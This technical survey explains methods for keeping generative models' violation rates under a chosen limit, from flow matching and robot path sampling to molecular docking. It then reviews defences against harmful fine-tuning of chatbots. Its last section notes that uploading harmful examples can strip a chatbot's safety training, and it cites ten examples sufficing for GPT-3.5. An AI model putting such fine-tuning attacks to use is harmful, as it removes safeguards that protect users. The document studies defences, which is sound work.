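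The table restates their results as violation rates.

| Task | Limit (1 − b) | Ordinary flow matching | Primal-Dual Flow Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in two dimensions | 0.5% | 3.63% | 0.49% |
| Points in an 8-dimensional ball | 0.077% | 2.37% | 0.094% |
| Points in a 20-dimensional ball | 0.252% | 9.08% | 0.245% |
| Chaotic dynamics, clean data | 2% | 85.81% | 2.26% |
| Chaotic dynamics, degraded data | 10% | 90.18% | 9.52% |
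| Fingerprints | 1% | 27.26% | 0.72% |
| Molecules | 40% | 67.23% | 51.25% |

Four of the seven results meet the limit. The eight-dimensional result falls only slightly short of its target satisfaction rate, at 99.906 percent against 99.923, but it has 22 percent more violations than the limit allows. The average covers a million samples, so sampling noise does not explain the miss. The molecule results, which require every atom to have a valid number of bonds, miss by a wide margin and exceed even the loose limit of 40 percent.

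In the chaotic-dynamics task, the outputs are short histories of a system governed by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos. A numerical solver checks how closely each history obeys the equation. None of the clean training data violate the constraint, but 86 percent of the histories generated by ordinary flow matching do.

About 61 percent of the training examples in the degraded data violate the rule. Discarding them and training on the rest still gave a violation rate of 67 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Primal-Dual Flow Matching. It also made some features of the outputs less accurate.

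The new method lost little fidelity on the measures that Huan and colleagues report. On the clean chaotic data, the error in one summary of the dynamics was 23 percent higher than with ordinary flow matching, while the error in another was 41 percent lower. In the 20-dimensional test, the distance from the training distribution rose from 0.0087 to 0.0101, but it fell in eight dimensions. These measures summarize whole distributions, so they might not reflect the loss of a rare but valuable kind of output.

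An operator without the original data could in principle sample from a finished model and use those samples as the data set. Ideally, this would produce the same reweighting of the finished model that was derived earlier for a chance constraint. The experiments do not test this, and the predictor could be a weak point. Huan and colleagues note that it needs enough acceptable outputs to learn from, but a model that rarely violates its criterion would supply too few unacceptable ones. At a violation rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 generated paths contain only about ten violations.

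### Constraining a whole distribution

Some requirements concern more than one probability, such as the full distribution of ages among the people in generated images. *Score Correction for Generative Models with Probabilistic Constraints* (ICML 2026) introduces DualScore, which lets the operator specify the whole distribution of an attribute. DualScore then looks for the model with that distribution that is closest to the pre-trained model in KL divergence. Each possible value of the attribute needs its own multiplier, so DualScore represents the multipliers with a neural network.

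The sampler adds the resulting correction to the base model's output at each step, so the base model's weights don't change. Like Smith and colleagues' target, the specified distribution must be matched exactly and is not an upper limit.

DualScore also allows the attribute to be partly random for a given output, as an unreliable detector's verdict is. Suppose a detector flags every violation and a random 2 percent of acceptable outputs. If 1 percent of outputs are violations, it flags about 3 percent of all outputs. An operator who wants a true violation rate of 1 percent should therefore set the target for flagged outputs at about 3 percent. A target of 1 percent would be unreachable, because the detector would flag 2 percent of outputs even if none were violations.

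## Can the limit be imposed during sampling, without retraining?

Yes. The simplest method, rejection sampling, works with any generative model. The operator draws outputs until one passes a check for violations, then releases that one. This takes an average of 1/(1 − p) draws per released output, where p is the base model's violation probability. If the checker never errs, the released outputs follow the closest distribution derived earlier for ε = 0.

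The average number of draws per released output is 1.1 at p = 0.10 and 10 at p = 0.90. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, object that the number of draws becomes extreme when acceptable outputs are rare. At p = 0.999, a diffusion model would have to run from start to finish a thousand times, on average, for each output it releases.

An operator can also cap the number of draws at n, releasing the first acceptable output, or the nth draw if none passes. If each draw has probability p of being a violation, the released output has probability pⁿ. A chatbot that fabricates 10 percent of its answers to a question would meet a limit of 1 percent with a single retry, while a model with p = 0.90 would need up to 44 draws. Screening doesn't change the relative probabilities among violations or among acceptable outputs, so the result is exactly the closest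 model to the original with a violation probability of pⁿ.

### Why accept any violations?

If the checker were perfect and draws took no compute, an operator who wanted no violations would have little reason to set ε above zero. When draws do take compute, allowing a few violations saves little on average. Sampling from the closest compliant model takes (1 − ε)/(1 − p) draws per output, so setting ε to 1 percent instead of zero saves 1 percent of the draws.

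Allowing some probability of an undesired output makes it possible to meet a deadline. At p = 0.90, 44 draws are always enough to meet a limit of 1 percent, but no fixed number of draws guarantees an acceptable output. If every draw fails, a chatbot can refuse to answer, but a robot moving at speed may have no equally safe default.

Real checkers also miss some violations, so discarding everything they flag leaves a positive violation probability that nobody chose, even when the nominal limit is zero. Some verdicts also come too late. Chemists may learn that a molecule is toxic only after making and testing it, and a chatbot that displays its reply word by word has already shown the first half when the checker reads the second. In such cases the operator can only make violations less likely beforehand.

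A strict ban (ε = 0) can also remove useful outputs, because the criterion usually only approximates what the operator cares about. For example, a toxicity threshold may block a frank answer about drug overdoses. A positive ε lets some of these answers through, but the closest compliant model keeps all violations in their original proportions, so most of the violations that remain may be replies that nobody wants.

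### Adjusting the tilt while a robot moves

Rejection sampling learns nothing from its failures, since each new draw is as likely to fail as the last. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead shift a diffusion model's noise toward values that produce compliant robot paths, and then screen the paths. They aim for the tilted distribution

q(x) = p0(x) · exp( −βΦ(x) ) / Z,

where Φ is the penalty described earlier, zero for a path that obeys every rule and positive for any other. The tilt strength β plays the part of λ.

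Their Proposition 1 is the earlier result that strengthening the tilt drives the violation probability toward zero. Before rescaling, compliant paths keep their original weight, so Z equals p0(A), the base probability of a compliant path, plus the weight that violating paths retain. The violation probability is 1 − p0(A)/Z. As β grows, violating paths lose their weight and Z falls toward p0(A), so the violation probability falls toward zero. The argument requires only that p0(A) is positive.

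The mildest violations determine how large β must be, because they lose weight most slowly as β increases. In the experiments, a path that crosses a straight boundary by 1 centimetre at one point has a penalty of about 0.01. It keeps 90 percent of its weight at β = 10 and 0.003 percent at β = 1,000.

To sample from the tilted distribution, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues work with the long vector z of normal noise that determines the path, Ψ(z). They look for vectors with a probability density proportional to exp(−U(z)), where

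U(z) = ½‖z‖² + βΦ(Ψ(z)).

The first term favours vectors that the ordinary sampler would be likely to draw, and the second penalises vectors that lead to violations. Feeding such vectors to the unchanged model gives paths with the tilted distribution. The search for them uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeats three operations:

1. Shift z slightly in the direction that lowers U, using a gradient computed through all 20 denoising steps.
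2. Add a little fresh noise to z.
3. Accept the new z or keep the old one, with a probability that corrects for the finite size of the move.

If the algorithm runs long enough, its vectors follow the target distribution. The robot's controller makes only five moves for each of four candidate paths before choosing an action, and there is no proof that five are enough. The controller also replaces one of the four vectors with a fresh draw at every control step, which should help it find paths that small moves would miss.

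After checking the four paths, the controller adjusts the tilt:

β ← β + 500·(f − δ), kept between 0 and 10,000,

where f is the fraction of paths that failed and δ is the target. With δ = 0.25, β rises by 375 if all four fail and falls by 125 if none does. The primal-dual loop updates λ in the same way, but there the problem stays fixed. Here the robot has moved by the next update, and the right β may have changed.

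In the test task, a simulated robot arm must move past six obstacles to a goal line while avoiding extra forbidden regions that were absent from the training data. The table shows averages over three layouts, with 50 runs per method on each. A run succeeds if the arm reaches the line without entering a forbidden region. The last two rows are versions of an earlier method that moves paths onto the permitted set during denoising.

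| Method | Successful runs | Steps in a forbidden region, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0% | 16.66 |
| Base model with checking | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Fixed tilt, β = 10 | 64.7% | 2.12 |
| Adjusted tilt | 82.7% | 0.73 |
| Projection (DPCC-C) | 71.3% | 0.89 |
| Projection (DPCC-T) | 64.0% | 1.85 |

Checking accounts for most of the improvement over the base model. In the easiest layout, checking alone succeeds in 90 percent of runs, and adding tilting raises this only to 94 percent. Tilting helps more in the other two layouts, where checking alone succeeds in fewer than half of the runs. The comparison with projection depends on the safety margin. When the controllers treat each forbidden region as 2.5 centimetres larger than it is, DPCC-C succeeds in every run of the hardest layout, compared with 90 percent for the adjusted tilt. Tilting takes about 1.0 second per control step, compared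 with 0.7 for projection.

These results are good evidence that tilting makes a robot safer, but not that it can hold the violation probability at a chosen level. In the hardest layout with the safety margin, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried targets of 5, 25 and 50 percent, and on average 24, 25 and 25 percent of paths failed, respectively.

The failures seem to come in clusters. With the 5 percent target, the controller found no acceptable path on 17 percent of control steps, even after extra attempts. All four original candidates must have failed on those steps, so those steps account for at least 17 percentage points of the 24 percent failure rate. On the remaining steps, no more than about 8 percent of candidates failed on average. A likely explanation is that the arm was sometimes so close to a forbidden region that the base model generated almost no paths that avoided it, and a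 stronger tilt couldn't create one.

When no candidate passes, the controller continues the last plan for up to three steps, then takes the candidate with the smallest violation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call these choices heuristics without guarantees. With the 5 percent target, 96 percent of runs still succeeded. For a robot, the probability that the executed path violates the constraint matters more than the probability that a candidate does, and the tilt controls the former only indirectly.

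### Chance-constrained Flow Matching

Some rules exclude almost everything the base model produces. For example, a simulated fluid may have to match a given initial state to within 10⁻¹³, which a random sample almost never does. Rejection sampling would then accept almost nothing, and tilting would have almost no valid samples to upweight, so the sampler has to change the outputs instead of reweighting them. Projection does this by replacing a sample with the nearest point that satisfies the rule.

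The difficulty is deciding when to project. Flow matching assumes a straight line from a noise sample x_0 to a finished sample x_1,

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1,

with t running from 0 to 1. Repeated projection applies the rule after every sampling step. But at t = 0.5 the sample is still half noise, and forcing it to obey a rule meant for finished samples can spoil the result. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* introduces a method, CCFM, that starts with a loose version of the rule and tightens it. Each round has four parts:

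1. Take an ordinary sampling step to reach x_t.
2. Work out where the straight line would end, x_1 = (x_t − (1 − t)·x_0)/t, but replace x_0 with a random draw Z from the noise distribution, since earlier corrections may have moved the sample off its original line.
3. Require this endpoint to satisfy the rule with probability at least α over the draw of Z.
4. Move x_t to the nearest point that meets the requirement.

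The level α is ½·tⁿ, where n sets how fast the requirement tightens. If the rule is linear and the noise is normal, the requirement reduces to an ordinary inequality. Suppose the output is a single number that must be at least 2, and n = 1. CCFM then requires x_t to be at least −1.28 at t = 0.1, 0.66 at t = 0.5 and 1.79 at t = 0.9, whereas repeated projection would require at least 2 every time. For nonlinear rules, CCFM uses a linear approximation.

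The probability in this constraint is therefore over Z, an imaginary starting point drawn anew at an intermediate step. It is not the probability that a finished output breaks the rule. It also doesn't measure the uncertainty about which finished sample x_t will become, because Z is drawn without using what x_t reveals about its own starting noise. The level α is at most one half, which would allow up to half of finished outputs to break the rule if it applied to them.

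The guarantee about finished outputs comes from the last step. At t = 1 the noise drops out of the formula, so the endpoint satisfies the rule with probability 1 or 0, and any positive α requires that probability to be 1. The last projection therefore imposes a hard constraint if the sampler can compute it exactly. Any other sampler that ended with an exact projection would have the same guarantee. The only possible benefit of the earlier, looser projections is better sample quality.

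In a small test, the rule allowed only points on two vertical lines, and the correct share of samples on each line was known. The error in these shares was 0.080 when projecting only at the end, 0.231 with repeated projection, and 0.025 with CCFM. A theorem in the paper bounds how far corrections can move the final sample from the one the unconstrained sampler would have produced. Early corrections can have larger effects because every later step may amplify them. No theorem shows that CCFM's outputs approach the base distribution restricted to the rule.

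The docking experiment places small molecules in the binding pockets of 363 proteins. The base model is FlexDock, and the standard PoseBusters test checks whether each predicted pose is physically plausible. When a method generates several candidates, a separate model picks one. The table restates the results as failure rates.

| Candidates | Sampling steps | FlexDock | Repeated projection | CCFM |
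|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 79.7% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 42.1% | 43.8% | 21.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 19.5% | 23.5% | 15.0% |

CCFM helps most when computing time is short, but its failure rate never comes close to zero. The docking rules are too complex for an exact projection, so the sampler moves atoms apart or together for a limited number of rounds, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The poses are more plausible but not much more accurate. With one candidate and ten steps, 32.2 percent of ligands were within 2 ångströms of the true position, compared with 31.6 percent for FlexDock. The published comparison doesn't include a version that corrects the pose only at the end, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the chance-constrained steps.

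In the fluid-flow experiment, exact projection is possible. The base model missed the required starting state by 0.13 on average, while CCFM matched it exactly and conserved mass to within rounding error. CCFM's flows were also more realistic, with a mean squared error in the average flow of 0.08, against 0.15 for the base model. Repeated projection did almost as well here, at 0.10, but the harm from projecting early depends on the problem. In a second experiment, on a reacting and diffusing chemical, repeated projection raised the error from 0.053 to 0.081, while CCFM lowered it to 0.033.

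### Steering toward acceptable outputs

If the base model does produce some acceptable outputs, a sampler can aim for them from the start. Let a(x_t) be the probability that an unfinished sample x_t will end as an acceptable output if the base model completes it. Guo and colleagues add the term

g(t)² · ∇ log a(x_t)

to the direction in which a diffusion model moves at each moment, where g(t) is the strength of the sampler's noise. The extra term pushes the sample toward states from which success is more likely. Mathematicians call this conditioning by Doob's h-transform. With the exact a, and with starting noise reweighted in proportion to a, the outputs have the same distribution as under rejection sampling, but each takes only one run. To allow violations at a rate ε, one would replace a with the weight given earlier for fine-tuning diffusion models.

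Guo and colleagues estimate a with a network like the predictor in Primal-Dual Flow Matching, trained on runs of the base model. A second network can learn the gradient of a directly, because a network that predicts a well may still have an inaccurate gradient. If acceptable outputs are very rare, most of the base model's runs produce unacceptable ones, so some of the computation that rejection sampling would need moves into training.

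The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned term. Guo and colleagues prove that if its error never exceeds η, the outputs are within a total variation distance of η·g_max·√T/2 of the ideal ones, where T is the length of the sampling process and g_max is the largest value of g. The ideal outputs contain no violations, so this distance also bounds the violation probability. If T and g_max are both 1, an error of 0.02 would allow up to 1 percent violations. A method designed for a hard constraint therefore gives something like a chance constraint whose limit is set by η rather than by the operator.

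Keeping the error small everywhere is hard, because ∇ log a can grow without bound near the edge of the acceptable set as sampling ends. The proof also omits the error the algorithms introduce by starting from ordinary noise instead of the reweighted noise. This error is small only if the starting noise has little influence on the output.

In one test, the base distribution is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and only values above 3 are acceptable. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the generated and ideal samples was 0.069 with one network and 0.044 with two. Since no ideal sample lies below 3, at most 6.9 percent of the generated samples could have fallen below 3 with one network, and at most 4.4 percent with two. That is a large improvement on the base model's 84 percent, but it doesn't show that there were no violations.

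A test on share prices was less successful. Guo and colleagues asked for scenarios in which Tesla's stock loses more than 5 percent in ten days. In base-model scenarios that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio of four stocks lost 2.2 percent on average over the last five days. With the learned term at its theoretical strength, the average loss was at most 0.4 percent. Raising the strength by hand to 2 or 5, depending on the algorithm, increased the average loss to between 1.1 and 1.3 percent.

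### Guarantees that hold for every sample

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) describes corrections that don't require predicting how a sample will end. The method needs a function b(x) that is at least zero when x obeys the rule and negative otherwise. Pure noise usually breaks the rule, so the sampler starts with enough slack to cover the initial violation and reduces it to zero by the last step. If b starts at −4 and the slack shrinks evenly, b can be as low as −2 halfway through but must be at least 0 at the end. At each step, the sampler draws the noise first and then adds the smallest correction that keeps the sample within the current slack.

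The guarantee follows by induction. The first state is within its allowance, and each push keeps the next state within a slightly smaller allowance, so the finished sample obeys the rule whatever noise the sampler drew. The proof assumes that every push satisfies the exact condition, but in practice the sampler solves a linear approximation, and Gadginmath and colleagues give no general bound on how large the accumulated error can get. They still report that every sample obeyed its constraint in experiments on physical trajectories, images and robot actions.

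The method needs a function with a gradient, so it cannot work from yes-or-no labels alone. The guarantee is also weaker for image generators that work in a compressed space and decode the result into pixels, because a rule about pixels holds only up to the decoder's reconstruction error.

Gadginmath and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest push at each step minimises that step's contribution to an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model, but not the total over all steps. The method therefore doesn't necessarily find the compliant distribution closest to the base model. The bound divides the squared size of each push by the squared noise strength, so correcting a sample early, while it is still noisy, adds less to the bound. This is consistent with the bound for CCFM, in which early corrections can do the most damage, because that bound measures how far an individual sample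 moves, whereas the KL bound measures how easily the sampler's own noise could have produced the same movement.

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) restricts the generator's input noise instead of correcting its samples. The method treats the generator as a fixed function from a noise vector to a planned path, and searches for boxes of noise vectors that lead only to paths that follow given rules. For each box, a program called a neural network verifier tries to prove that no vector inside it produces a path that breaks them. The sampler then draws only from the proven boxes, keeping the vectors' original relative probabilities. The rules can involve time, for example requiring a path to reach a goal within a certain period while always avoiding an obstacle.

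The resulting violation probability is exactly zero if the verifier's bounds are correct. Giacomarra and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks and diffusion models on four planning tasks, and report that the certified generators were always correct and that ordinary guidance was not. The certificate applies to one fixed starting situation, so a robot that starts somewhere else needs a new certificate.

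The drawback is that a verifier may fail to prove that many safe noise vectors are safe. The sampler never uses those vectors, so it may lose some acceptable paths altogether. If the proven boxes contain 1 percent of the noise probability, the sampler's noise distribution diverges from the original by log 100, or 4.6 nats, even if the base model rarely breaks the rule. The divergence between the distributions of finished paths can be smaller but not larger. Long noise vectors make the problem worse. A single box that covers the central 90 percent of each of 100 independent coordinates contains only 0.003 percent of the probability.

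### Language models, one token at a time

Language models allow an exact version of steering because each token comes from a finite list. Let a be the probability that the base model will complete the text so far into an acceptable reply. Multiplying the probability of each possible next token by the value of a after that token, and rescaling, gives the same distribution of replies as rejection sampling. Replies are then acceptable with probability 1, provided that a is exact and the base model can produce an acceptable reply.

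For some rules, the program only has to check whether a is zero. For example, if the rule bans a phrase, the program can block any token that would complete it. This guarantees compliance as long as at least one permitted token always remains, but it can distort the distribution of replies.

Suppose a model begins its reply with one of two openings, each half of the time. The first leads to a violation in 90 percent of cases and the second in 10 percent, so only 10 percent of the base model's acceptable replies use the first opening. If the program blocks violations only as they are about to occur, half of the replies still use it. The divergence from the base model is then 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for rejection sampling. The divergence is higher because the program acts only after the opening has been chosen, whereas the exact a would have made the first opening less likely from the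 start.

Most criteria for chatbots don't allow such a simple check. Whether a reply will contain a fabricated fact depends on words the model hasn't yet written, so a program has to estimate a, and an estimate cannot guarantee compliance. The operator can still check each finished reply and draw again if it fails, and good steering reduces the number of draws. If steering lowers the violation probability from 90 to 30 percent, the average number of draws falls from 10 to 1.4. Even with good steering, the replies that pass are only as reliable as the final checker.

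## What happened when a chance constraint was used to fine-tune language models?

The models gave harmful replies about as often after fine-tuning as before. Entesari and Fazlyab trained three chatbots on data that was half harmful, under a chance constraint with a limit of 5 percent. After fine-tuning, the chatbots still gave harmful replies to 34 to 79 percent of a set of harmful prompts, depending on the model and the task. Each rate was within about one percentage point of the rate before fine-tuning. Without the constraint, the rates rose by 11 to 29 points.

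The experiment deals with harmful fine-tuning. Some companies let customers upload examples and receive a chatbot trained on them. If the examples include harmful requests with compliant replies, the chatbot can lose its earlier safety training. Even harmless examples can weaken that training. Entesari and Fazlyab cite a finding that ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards.

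### What the constraint limits

The operator needs a set of safety examples, each a prompt x_i with a safe reply y_i, and a reference model, which is the chatbot just before fine-tuning. The degradation on an example is

Δ_i = log π_ref(y_i | x_i) − log π(y_i | x_i),

where π_ref and π are the probabilities that the reference model and the fine-tuned model give to the safe reply. It is positive when fine-tuning has made that reply less likely. The constraint allows Δ_i to exceed τ on at most a fraction α of the examples. With the settings in the main experiments, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5 percent of the safe replies may become more than about 10 percent less likely.

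Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with the ramp surrogate, at a steepness of β = 10. With these numbers the ramp simplifies:

max(1 + 10(Δ_i − 0.1), 0) = 10 · max(Δ_i, 0).

Training therefore requires the mean of max(Δ_i, 0) to be at most 0.005. This is an average constraint, but replies that become more likely cannot offset those that become less likely. Peng and colleagues modify their cost in the same way. The condition is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If every safe reply became 1 percent less likely, the mean would be twice the limit, even though no reply would be near the threshold of 0.1.

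### Correcting the gradient

Plain fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇L, where L is the loss on the customer's data. Let g be the mean of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. At each step, Entesari and Fazlyab look for the direction d closest to −∇L that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg.

The left-hand side is the rate at which g changes as the weights move along d. When g is exactly 0, it may not rise. When g is negative, it may rise at a rate proportional to the remaining slack, and when g is positive, it has to fall. The constant κ sets how fast. The solution is

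d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max( 0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖² ).

The term −∇g · ∇L is the rate at which plain fine-tuning would raise g. Adding κg gives the amount by which that rate exceeds the permitted rate. Dividing this excess by ‖∇g‖² gives λ, the smallest multiple of −∇g that removes the excess when added to the step. If there is no excess, λ is 0 and the step is the same as in plain fine-tuning.

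Suppose a model has two weights and plain fine-tuning would move them by (3, 1). Let ∇g be (0, 2) and g be 0. The plain step would raise g at a rate of 2, so λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and the corrected step is (3, 0). The first weight, which doesn't affect the constraint, moves as before. The program calculates λ afresh at every step, whereas a primal-dual loop builds it up from past violations. The operator doesn't have to choose a penalty weight.

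Control engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function. Gadginmath and colleagues use one to correct a sample during generation, while Entesari and Fazlyab correct the model's weights during training. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, had already applied the same calculation to general optimisation problems. They prove that, under a regularity condition on the constraints, a solution that starts within the limits stays within them, so a user can stop the process at any time and have an acceptable answer. A solution that starts slightly outside the limits moves back toward them. As κ grows, the method approaches the projected gradient method, which applies a correction only at the boundary.

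The proof assumes continuous motion and exact gradients, but chatbot training takes finite steps and estimates the gradients from small batches. Entesari and Fazlyab estimate g and ∇g from ten safety examples at a time. One violation among ten is twice the 5 percent limit, so a model exactly at the limit would appear to exceed it in 40 percent of batches. Other batches would miss real violations. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this and suggest adding a safety margin ρ to g, but don't give its value in the experiments.

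Two further choices weaken the link between the proof and the experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 100,000, the inverse of the learning rate. Under a linear approximation of g, this lets a single step use up all the remaining slack and requires it to remove any excess. They also train with the AdamW optimiser, which adds momentum and rescales the step for each weight separately, so the weights don't move in the direction d that the formula gives.

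The correction needs a second gradient, which roughly doubles the time per training step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds on the smallest model. Two of the competing defences, SafeGrad and AsFT, take even longer.

### The experiment

The three chatbots were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B. Entesari and Fazlyab first gave each one a short round of safety training on 5,000 prompts with safe replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset. This produced the reference model for each chatbot. They later used the same 5,000 pairs as the safety examples in the constraint.

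The researchers then fine-tuned each reference model on 1,000 examples, with 20 passes through the data. Half the examples taught a task and half were harmful requests with compliant replies. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), sorting news stories into four topics (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They repeated each run with three random seeds.

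To measure harm, the researchers gave the chatbots 700 harmful prompts held out from training. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply fell into each of several categories of harm, and a reply counted as harmful if any probability was above 0.4. They measured accuracy on 200 test questions per task.

The researchers compared the method with plain fine-tuning and seven published defences. Vaccine and Booster change the safety training before fine-tuning. Lisa, SafeGrad, AsFT and SaLoRA change the fine-tuning itself. SafeLoRA acts after fine-tuning and removes the parts of the weight changes that point away from safe behaviour. The table gives the share of harmful replies, with the best of the seven defences in the last column.

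| Model | Task | Reference model | Plain fine-tuning | Chance constraint | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 36.3% (SafeLoRA) |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 35.8% (SafeLoRA) |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% (AsFT) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.9% (AsFT) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 50.9% (SafeLoRA) |
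| Qwen-3.5-9B | GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 50.1% (SafeLoRA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 79.4% (SafeLoRA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 79.0% (SafeLoRA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 77.8% (SafeLoRA) |

The chance constraint gave the lowest rate in four of the nine cases, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. These margins are too small to show which method is best, since the chance constraint's rate in the first row has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across the three seeds. The gap from plain fine-tuning is 10 to 28 points and is clearly real.

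Entesari and Fazlyab also report percentiles of the classifier's harm probability, and say their method is built to control these percentiles. On both Qwen models, SafeLoRA had a lower 90th percentile than the chance constraint on all three tasks. On the larger model, the gap was 0.05 to 0.10.

The method also kept the rate of harmful replies fairly steady as the share of harmful training data grew. On the smaller Qwen model with SST-2, raising that share from 5 to 50 percent increased the rate only from 31.1 to 34.0 percent, compared with an increase from 42.5 to 54.6 percent under plain fine-tuning. SafeLoRA's rate was just as steady but slightly higher.

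### Accuracy on the tasks

On the two classification tasks, chatbots trained under the constraint scored between 90 and 99 percent, usually a few points below the best defence. With SST-2 on the larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA and AsFT were both slightly less harmful and more accurate than the constrained chatbot. The methods differ more on the mathematics task. Each cell below gives the share of harmful replies, then the accuracy, both in percent. "Original" is the chatbot as its developer released it.

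| GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 / 28.0 | 43.4 / 38.0 | 55.3 / 18.5 |
| Reference | 35.0 / 17.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
| Chance constraint | 36.0 / 26.7 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 / 13.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| AsFT | 34.8 / 13.8 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 79.6 / 20.5 |
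| SafeGrad | 49.5 / 54.2 | 61.3 / 31.7 | 82.4 / 35.8 |
| Booster | 71.5 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 59.7 | 90.8 / 34.2 |

The best evidence for the method is that fine-tuning under the chance constraint improved mathematical accuracy on all three models while keeping harm at the reference level. Models fine-tuned with SafeLoRA or AsFT stayed near that level but learned little or no mathematics. Models fine-tuned with SafeGrad or Booster often learned more but became more harmful.

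The accuracy figures are noisy, though. The 26.7 percent for the smaller Qwen model has a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds. In a separate comparison on the same task, the chance-constrained model had a harm rate of 30.3 percent but an accuracy of only 14.0 percent, no better than the baselines that Entesari and Fazlyab criticize for failing to learn the task.

Some operators would also prefer SafeGrad's trade-off on the smaller Qwen model when only 5 percent of the data was harmful. SafeGrad's accuracy was about 23 points higher than the chance constraint's (62.3 versus 39.5 percent), and its share of harmful replies was about 3 points higher (41.5 versus 38.6 percent).

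The whole procedure looks worse in comparison with the original chatbots, which were both safer and more accurate than the versions trained under the constraint in five of the nine cases. The initial safety training made the smaller Qwen model safer but the other two models considerably more harmful, and training under the chance constraint then kept them that way. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the scoring. On the two classification tasks, an answer counts as correct if it contains the right label anywhere, which favours wordy replies, and the smaller Qwen model's original score of 100 percent on AG News is hard to explain otherwise. But the larger Qwen model also lost accuracy on mathematics, where the final answer had to match exactly.

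### Why did a 5 percent limit allow 34 percent harmful replies?

The constraint allows at most 5 percent of the listed safe replies to become less likely than they were under the reference model. It can therefore preserve that model's level of safety, but it doesn't require any particular level. If fine-tuning changed nothing, no example would violate the constraint, and the smaller Qwen model would still answer 35 percent of the harmful prompts harmfully.

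The constraint preserves even the reference model's level of safety only indirectly, because it covers only the listed replies. Suppose that on some prompt the reference model gives the listed safe reply 1 percent of the time, other safe replies 64 percent and harmful replies 35 percent. If fine-tuning replaced all the other safe replies with harmful ones but left the listed reply at 1 percent, the measured degradation would be zero, although the model would give harmful replies 99 percent of the time. In practice, a network that keeps the listed replies likely will tend to keep similar replies likely too, which is probably why the harm rates stayed so close to the reference model's.

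An experiment with a safer starting model shows how reliable this is. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defends a chatbot in two stages. The first stage, before fine-tuning, trains the chatbot so that harmful examples produce only small gradients, using a minimal correction with the same kind of closed form as the one above. The second stage, during fine-tuning, gives less weight to examples that look harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab took chatbots from the first stage and fine-tuned them either with Antibody's second stage or under their own constraint. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for the tasks SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, in that order.

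| Model | After Antibody's first stage | Then Antibody's second stage | Or then the chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 20.4 | 27.3 / 24.4 / 51.9 | 37.8 / 35.7 / 34.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 22.4 | 33.0 / 21.7 / 49.2 | 44.4 / 36.4 / 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6 | 47.0 / 50.8 / 72.1 | 63.5 / 64.1 / 54.3 |

Under the chance constraint, the harm rate rose by 12 to 22 points in all nine cases. On the smaller Qwen model, it ended at about the same level as when fine-tuning started from the less safe model. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the likelihood of the listed replies doesn't capture all of the safety that Antibody adds, and that they had tuned τ, β and α for a different reference model. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the harm rate can rise even when the constraint is met.

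The constraint still did better than Antibody's second stage on mathematics, where harm rose by 27 to 32 points under Antibody, but it did worse on the other two tasks. Antibody with both stages produced less harm than the chance constraint starting from the standard model in eight of nine cases. That comparison favours Antibody because its first stage trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three and produced a much safer starting model.

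To limit how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, the constraint would have to apply to replies the chatbot itself generates, as judged by a classifier or reward model. Entesari and Fazlyab leave this to future work. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Beyond Expectations*, where an operator can request an improvement at any chosen quantile of the reward. Requiring the 5 percent quantile to reach some value is the same as requiring at most 5 percent of replies to score below it, which is a chance constraint on the chatbot's own replies.

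### The missing comparison with an average constraint

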